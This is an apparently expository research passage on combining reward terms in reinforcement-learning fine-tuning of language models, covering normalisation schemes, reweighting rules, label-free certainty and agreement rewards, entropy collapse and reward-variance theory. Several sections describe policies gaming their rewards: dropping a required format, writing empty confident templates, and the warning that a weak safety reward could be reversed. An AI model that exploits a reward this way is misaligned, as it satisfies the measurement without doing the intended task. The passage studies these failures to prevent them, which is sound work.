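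Conditioned rewards make such correlations common. Olaleye and colleagues trained a model on school mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a reward of 0.3 for the required format, given only for correct answers. At the start nearly every correct answer had the right format, so the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98. During training, accuracy rose from 68% to 81%, but the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 because the model could drop the format without losing correctness. Olaleye and colleagues warn that a lightly weighted safety reward could be reversed in the same way. Under GDPO, the format reward and accuracy both improved, and accuracy reached 86%.

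On tool calls, whitening gave a training reward 3.8% higher than GDPO's with three reward terms and 3.9% higher with four, but its accuracy on new requests was 0.8 and 3.0 points lower. With two terms, it did worse than GDPO on both measures. Whitening also normalises over the batch instead of within groups, and a control run with two terms provides weak evidence that this change caused the lower training reward in that setting. Olaleye and colleagues do not recommend whitening to improve accuracy, and they acknowledge that correlation needs no correction if the designer intends the weights to apply to the original scores.

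### When a term is already mastered

An example from He and colleagues uses four responses to show how a nearly mastered term can keep its influence under GDPO. On a mastered term, the first response scores 0.05 below average and the second 0.05 above, which is only noise. On a term the policy has just begun to learn, only the first response succeeds. After normalisation, the noise becomes −1.41 and 1.41, while the success becomes 1.73 for the first response and −0.58 for the others. The totals are 0.32 for the first response and 0.83 for the second, so the noise reverses their order.

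SAW, short for Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting, gives each term a weight proportional to its coefficient of variation over the batch:

wₖ = CVₖ / Σⱼ CVⱼ, with CVₖ = (standard deviation of term k) / (mean of term k)

Under GRPO, these weights multiply the raw scores. Under GDPO, they multiply the normalised scores, with an extra factor equal to the number of terms. If a term can be zero or negative, SAW first shifts it so that its lowest possible value is just above zero.

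For a reward of 0 or 1 with success rate p, the coefficient of variation is √((1 − p)/p), which is 1 when p is 50% and 0.23 when p is 95%. If one term has a success rate of 50% and another has 95%, SAW gives the easier one 19% of the weight. The saturation-aware rule, (1 − s)^γ, gives it 9% when γ = 1.

He and colleagues tested SAW on tool calls. Correctness levelled off after about 25 to 30 steps, while format was still improving. With SAW added to GRPO, format then rose faster and plateaued sooner, while final accuracy changed less.

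| Training | Accuracy, 1.5B | Accuracy, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.6 | 36.3 |
| GRPO with SAW | 33.5 | 36.4 |
| GDPO | 33.8 | 35.6 |
| GDPO with SAW | 34.0 | 36.6 |

Each figure is the average of four evaluations, which does not measure variation between training runs. On summarising Reddit posts, SAW raised the combined score for quality and conciseness from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20 under GRPO, and from 18.8 to 19.1 under GDPO. The same judge model produced both these scores and the training rewards. SAW added less than 3% to the time per step, whereas the gradient-based rule of Lu and colleagues added 159% to 189%, with accuracy close to SAW's.

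Both rules can give an objective a large weight, as if it were difficult, when its scores barely differ. In the four-reply example, fluency scores of 0.01, 0, 0 and 0 have a coefficient of variation of 2, compared with 0.82 for non-toxicity and for relevance. If the whole batch looked like that group, SAW would give fluency 55% of the weight. The saturation-aware rule with γ = 1 would give it half, because its average is close to the bottom of its range. Conversely, a relevance score that stays between 0.75 and 0.85 has a low coefficient of variation even if it separates good answers from bad ones.

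Wang and colleagues work out when their saturation-aware rule changes the sign of a response's advantage. Suppose there are two terms, and a response does well on the more saturated one and badly on the other. Let χ be the ratio of its weighted gain on the first to its weighted loss on the second, before any discount, with χ greater than 1. If the terms have reached fractions s₁ and s₂ of their ranges, the sign changes when γ exceeds

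ln χ / ln( (1 − s₂) / (1 − s₁) )

The threshold is 0.53 when the gain is three times the loss, s₁ = 0.95 and s₂ = 0.6. The policy would learn to produce more such responses under GDPO and fewer with γ = 0.75.

In their most informative experiment, Wang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on correctness and a length reward that falls to zero between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, using two or three seeds per method. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, with standard deviations across seeds.

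| Training | Accuracy, % | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2 ± 0.7 | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6 ± 1.0 | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4 ± 1.7 | 855 |
| Saturation-aware, γ = 0.75 | 49.9 ± 2.1 | 856 |

GDPO recovered much of the accuracy that GRPO lost, and reducing the weight on the mastered term recovered the rest. The two reweighting methods used about 75% more tokens than GDPO, which probably accounts for some of their advantage. Length cannot explain all of it, since GRPO's answers were nearly as long and much less accurate. The 2.5-point gap between SAW and the saturation-aware rule is too small to rank them with so few seeds.

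The saturation-aware rule has no safeguard for the term it discounts. In separate experiments with Qwen2.5, models trained with this rule were more accurate than those trained with GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. They exceeded the length limit more often in 10 of the 15, but never in more than 1.7% of responses. On code, their programs passed more tests on three of four benchmarks, but also failed to run more often on two of those three.

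## When a second term makes training steadier

A second term can also make training steadier by blocking a shortcut that the first term leaves open. The most direct evidence comes from *Two is better than one*, the paper with the maths runs that ended in no parseable answers. Its models train on maths problems without answer labels, so every reward must come from the model itself.

### Two signals that need no labels

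The first signal is agreement among the seven responses the policy writes to each problem. Each response's reward is the share of parseable answers that match its own. If four responses answer 12, two answer 15 and one gives no answer, the reward is 4/6 for each response that answers 12, 2/6 for each that answers 15 and 0 for the one with no answer. The signal also includes a bonus, with weight 0.1, for putting the answer in a box.

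The second signal is self-certainty, which measures how far the policy's next-token probabilities are from equal:

certainty = average over the response's tokens of KL( U ‖ π )

U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the score is 0 for equal probabilities and 2.08 for probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and it has no upper limit.

Both signals rest on the assumption that a model is more often right when it reaches an answer repeatedly or confidently. The researchers put the signals on a common scale with decoupled normalisation and gave each a weight of 0.5. They trained Qwen2.5 base models for 340 steps of 882 responses each, then tested them on school word problems (GSM8K) and 500 competition problems (MATH500).

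### How each signal fails alone

When certainty was the only reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to write an empty template. By step 60, its entropy had fallen from 2.4 to 0.08 nats and its responses had shrunk from about 990 tokens to about 100. A typical late response announces a step-by-step plan, repeats the words "Step 1: Determine Steve's age" and stops without an answer. The model can predict each word of such a text almost perfectly, so its certainty is high. Accuracy on GSM8K fell later than entropy, from 64.8% at step 80 to 22.4% at step 160 and zero by step 200.

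Training on the agreement reward alone failed in the opposite way. The model reached 75.0% on GSM8K at step 60, the highest peak of any label-free run at this size, then dropped from 71.8% to zero between steps 120 and 140. Entropy and response length rose after the collapse. The responses rambled, but their final answers converged, and the agreement reward measures only that convergence.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) gives a theoretical account of this failure. Rewarding the majority answer makes it more common, and because all prompts share the same parameters, the policy drifts towards one answer for every question. *JURY-RL* (2026) points to a further problem under GRPO. If a share v of the responses supports the majority answer, the advantages are

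√((1 − v)/v) for supporters and −√(v/(1 − v)) for dissenters

As v approaches 1, the advantage for supporters shrinks toward zero, while the penalty on dissenters grows without limit. In practice, the size of the group caps this penalty. In a group of seven with one dissenter, each supporter gets an advantage of 0.41 and the dissenter gets −2.45.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) also saw similar collapses. They tested several rewards based on certainty or agreement, and accuracy rose and then fell under all of them. They argue that such rewards only sharpen the preferences a model already has, which helps when its confident answers are mostly right.

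### What the pair changes

The table shows accuracy in percent. Collapse is the first checkpoint after the peak where accuracy is below half its peak value. KL-Cov is an extra penalty described below.

| Model and reward | GSM8K peak (step) | GSM8K collapse | GSM8K at step 340 | MATH500 peak | MATH500 collapse | MATH500 at step 340 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, correct labels | 74.9 (160) | none | 73.2 | 59.0 | none | 56.0 |
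| 1.5B, certainty | 72.9 (40) | 160 | 0.0 | 51.4 | 160 | 0.0 |
| 1.5B, agreement | 75.0 (60) | 140 | 0.0* | 55.6 | 140 | 1.4* |
| 1.5B, both | 73.2 (40) | 260 | 1.1 | 53.6 | 240 | 2.4 |
| 1.5B, both with KL-Cov | 73.0 (60) | none | 64.9 | 55.0 | none | 50.6 |
| 3B, correct labels | 87.0 (260) | none | 85.3 | 66.0 | none | 65.2 |
| 3B, certainty | 82.5 (40) | 280 | 0.0 | 61.2 | 280 | 0.8 |
| 3B, both | 83.6 (60) | none | 80.4 | 64.6 | none | 47.4 |
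| 3B, both with KL-Cov | 84.2 (40) | none | 80.1 | 64.0 | none | 62.2 |

(*This run ended at step 280.)

On GSM8K, the 1.5B model collapsed 100 steps later with both reward terms than with certainty alone, and on MATH500 it collapsed 80 steps later. The 3B model did not collapse with both terms, although it lost about a quarter of its peak accuracy on MATH500.

Each signal makes the other's shortcut less rewarding. The empty template gets no reward for agreement because it contains no answer, and a rambling response with a stock answer scores poorly on certainty. But a short, confident template that always ends in the same answer would score well on both, and the 1.5B model did end up writing short templates.

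Normalisation may help make that possible. When all seven answers agree, the agreement signal is constant within the group, so only certainty determines the advantages and the agreement term no longer restrains the certainty term. Such groups should become more common as the policy's answers converge.

He, Zuo and colleagues attribute the timing of collapse more to the model's initial preferences than to engineering choices. The choice of reward seems to matter too, since the same 1.5B model went much longer without collapsing when trained on both signals. However, each of these runs used only one seed.

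### The order of normalisation

The researchers also tried adding the raw signals before normalising the sum, with KL-Cov in place. GSM8K accuracy then peaked at 69.4% and fell to 46.5% by step 280. When they normalised each signal separately, accuracy peaked at 73.0% and was still 67.2% at step 280.

To find the cause, they measured how strongly each signal pushes on the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens. The training loss depends on the policy only through these log-probabilities, so by the chain rule

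∇θ loss = Jᵀ · ∇ℓ loss

where ℓ stands for the log-probabilities and J describes how they change with the parameters. J is the same for both signals, so the researchers compared only the second factor. When they added the signals before normalising, the gradient from certainty was 10 to 20 times as large as the one from agreement throughout training. With separate normalisation, the two were of similar size.

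This diagnostic largely measures effective weights. Each token's gradient is proportional to its response's score on the signal, so the ratio of the gradient norms mostly reflects the ratio of the standard deviations. If the signals are uncorrelated, a ratio of 10 to 20 means that agreement's correlation with the advantage is only 0.05 to 0.10. In that case, the composite was close to certainty alone, which had already proved easy to exploit. The norms do not show whether the two gradients conflict, and J may scale up one gradient more than the other.

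### KL-Cov

KL-Cov, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to preserve the variety of the policy's output by restraining a small number of tokens. For each token in the batch it computes

cᵢ = (log π(yᵢ) − average log π) · (Aᵢ − average A)

This is positive for a likely token in a good response and for an unlikely token in a bad one. The ordinary update makes the likely token more likely and the unlikely token less likely, which concentrates the policy's choices and lowers its entropy.

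In *Two is better than one*, the 2% of tokens with the highest values lose PPO's clip and get a penalty instead:

β_cov · | log( π / π_old ) |

The penalty discourages moving away from the policy that generated the batch, so it restrains step KL but not reference KL. Like clipping, it has no effect when the algorithm takes only one gradient step per batch.

Most of the selected tokens are probably unlikely ones. At a sampling temperature of 1, the average log-probability of sampled tokens is minus the entropy. When entropy has fallen to 0.3 nats, a token with a probability of 1 is only 0.3 above that average, whereas a token with a probability of 0.002 is about 5.9 below it. KL-Cov would then mainly protect unlikely tokens in poorly scored responses. The researchers worry about losing words such as "however" and "suppose", which often mark a turn in the reasoning.

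The researchers credit KL-Cov with controlling the outlier tokens that the two signals cannot control on their own. The comparison at 1.5B supports a large effect, but the sweep over β_cov makes the mechanism less certain. Runs with β_cov set to 0.0005, 0.05 and 0.1 all remained stable through step 280. For a token with an advantage of 1, the smallest value gives a penalty gradient about 1/2000 the size of the reward's. The researchers take this as a sign of robustness, but it is surprising that such a weak penalty would prevent a collapse. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) lists quite different settings for KL-Cov, with a coefficient of 1 on 0.02% of tokens.

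### Which part of the gain comes from the second term

Four runs of the 1.5B model separate the two changes, at least in part. The figures are percentage accuracy on GSM8K.

| Reward | Step 160 | End of run |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 22.4 | 0.0 |
| Certainty with KL-Cov | 46.2 | below 1 |
| Both signals | 69.5 | 1.1 |
| Both signals with KL-Cov | 68.3 | 64.9 |

At step 160, adding the agreement reward to the certainty reward raised accuracy by 47 points, and adding the KL-Cov penalty to both made little difference. By step 340, the run with both rewards but no KL-Cov had collapsed, so the penalty accounts for nearly all of the accuracy that remained in the run that used it. KL-Cov did not prevent collapse when certainty was the only reward, so stability late in training at this model size required both agreement and KL-Cov.

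At 3B, most of the accuracy gain came from the second term, agreement. It raised GSM8K accuracy at step 340 from zero to 80.4%, and KL-Cov added nothing. On MATH500, agreement raised accuracy from 0.8% to 47.4%, and KL-Cov raised it by another 14.8 points.

These comparisons don't include a run with agreement and KL-Cov but no certainty, so we cannot tell whether the final result needs both signals or only agreement and the penalty. The researchers also trained a 7B model, which scored 91.5% on GSM8K at step 240 with both signals and KL-Cov and zero with certainty alone, but that comparison adds agreement and KL-Cov at the same time.

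A model's entropy can fall very low without the model collapsing. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several methods of controlling entropy in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Under one of them, GTPO, entropy fell almost to zero early in training, but the 7B model still solved 71.0% of MATH500. KL-Cov had the best average accuracy at 7B, while the related method Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Around that collapse, nearly every response failed, so the rewards barely varied and most updates contained little information to help the model recover.

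### Rewards that barely vary

The lack of recovery has a simple mathematical explanation. With the average reward as the baseline, the expected gradient for one prompt is the average of (r − r̄) · ∇ log π. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

‖gradient‖ ≤ σ · √( average of ‖∇ log π‖² )

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's own responses. If σ is close to zero, the gradient is too, however good the reward is at ranking responses the policy never writes. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves a related result for language models and extends it to PPO. Adam does not solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, in which prompts with little variation still count for little.

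Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this into a bound on training time. They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3)

where V is the variance of the reward over the initial policy's responses, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps. It also shows that the higher derivatives shrink along with the gradient, so the policy cannot quickly escape the flat region.

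The experiments used Pythia-2.8B and rewards normalised to a common scale. Across seven rewards, the variance at the start correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the training reward after one epoch. One reward ranked every pair of responses correctly but had a variance of only 0.11, and the policy learned more slowly from it than from less accurate rewards with variances between 0.31 and 0.63. Variance alone correlated less strongly with true quality, at 0.83, but averaging it with accuracy raised the correlation to 0.94.

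Razin and colleagues suggest in passing that combining several reward models could make a flat objective less likely. They do not prove or test this, but the variance formula for two terms gives the condition. If the effective weights are e₁ and e₂ and the correlation is κ, adding the second term increases the variance when

κ > −e₂ / (2e₁)

Adding a second term makes the objective flatter if its correlation with the first is below −0.5 when the two have equal effective weights, or below −0.1 when the second has a fifth of the first's effective weight. If the terms cancel completely, there is no gradient.

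Unlike their sum, the average of two equally variable rewards never varies more than either one, but averaging can still help if each reward varies on prompts where the other is constant. Suppose one reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 on algebra problems and zero on geometry problems, and the other has the reverse. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.25 on both, so the policy can learn from every prompt, though more slowly on each.

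This theory is about training speed, not stability. A flat objective can produce very smooth training curves, and a term that restores the gradient may push the policy in a bad direction, as rewarding certainty does once all the answers agree. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a nearly flat reward is more likely to cause noisy updates than slow ones.

### A single reward model that needed stabilising

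Training with a single reward model can also be unstable. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee et al., 2025) describes NVIDIA's attempts to train a 7B policy on the scores of a 7B reward model. The runs collapsed early, and the researchers tried three remedies. The table gives the step of the best checkpoint before collapse and the score on ArenaHard, a test of answers to difficult user requests. Style control adjusts that score for features such as length.

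| Measures used | Step | ArenaHard | With style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, token-level loss | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| KL penalty, sequence-level loss | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| The same plus reward shaping | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

The first run already had the KL penalty, so the extension from 350 to 950 steps came from the other two measures. A token-level loss averages over all tokens in the batch, so a 900-token response has nine times the influence of a 100-token one. A sequence-level loss averages within each response first, which gives each response equal influence and removes some of the pressure towards longer text.

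Reward shaping standardises the scores within each group, then applies tanh to keep them between −1 and 1. This limits how much an outlier can shrink the differences between the other responses. In a group with scores of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and −40, the advantages of the responses scoring 6 and 0 differ by 0.39 under ordinary GRPO, and by 0.72 if GRPO normalises the shaped scores again. Shaping added 400 steps to the run, but the style-controlled score fell slightly, so the longer run did not clearly produce a better model.

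With a 72B reward model and a different 8B policy, training was stable without any of these measures. The ArenaHard score was 91.0 without them and 90.0 with all three. Wang, Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger reward model's more accurate and consistent scores.

Their standard recipe for the 72B reward model contains a second, very large term. If a response to an English prompt includes text in another language, its reward becomes the lowest score in the batch minus 10. The researchers report stable training with this penalty.
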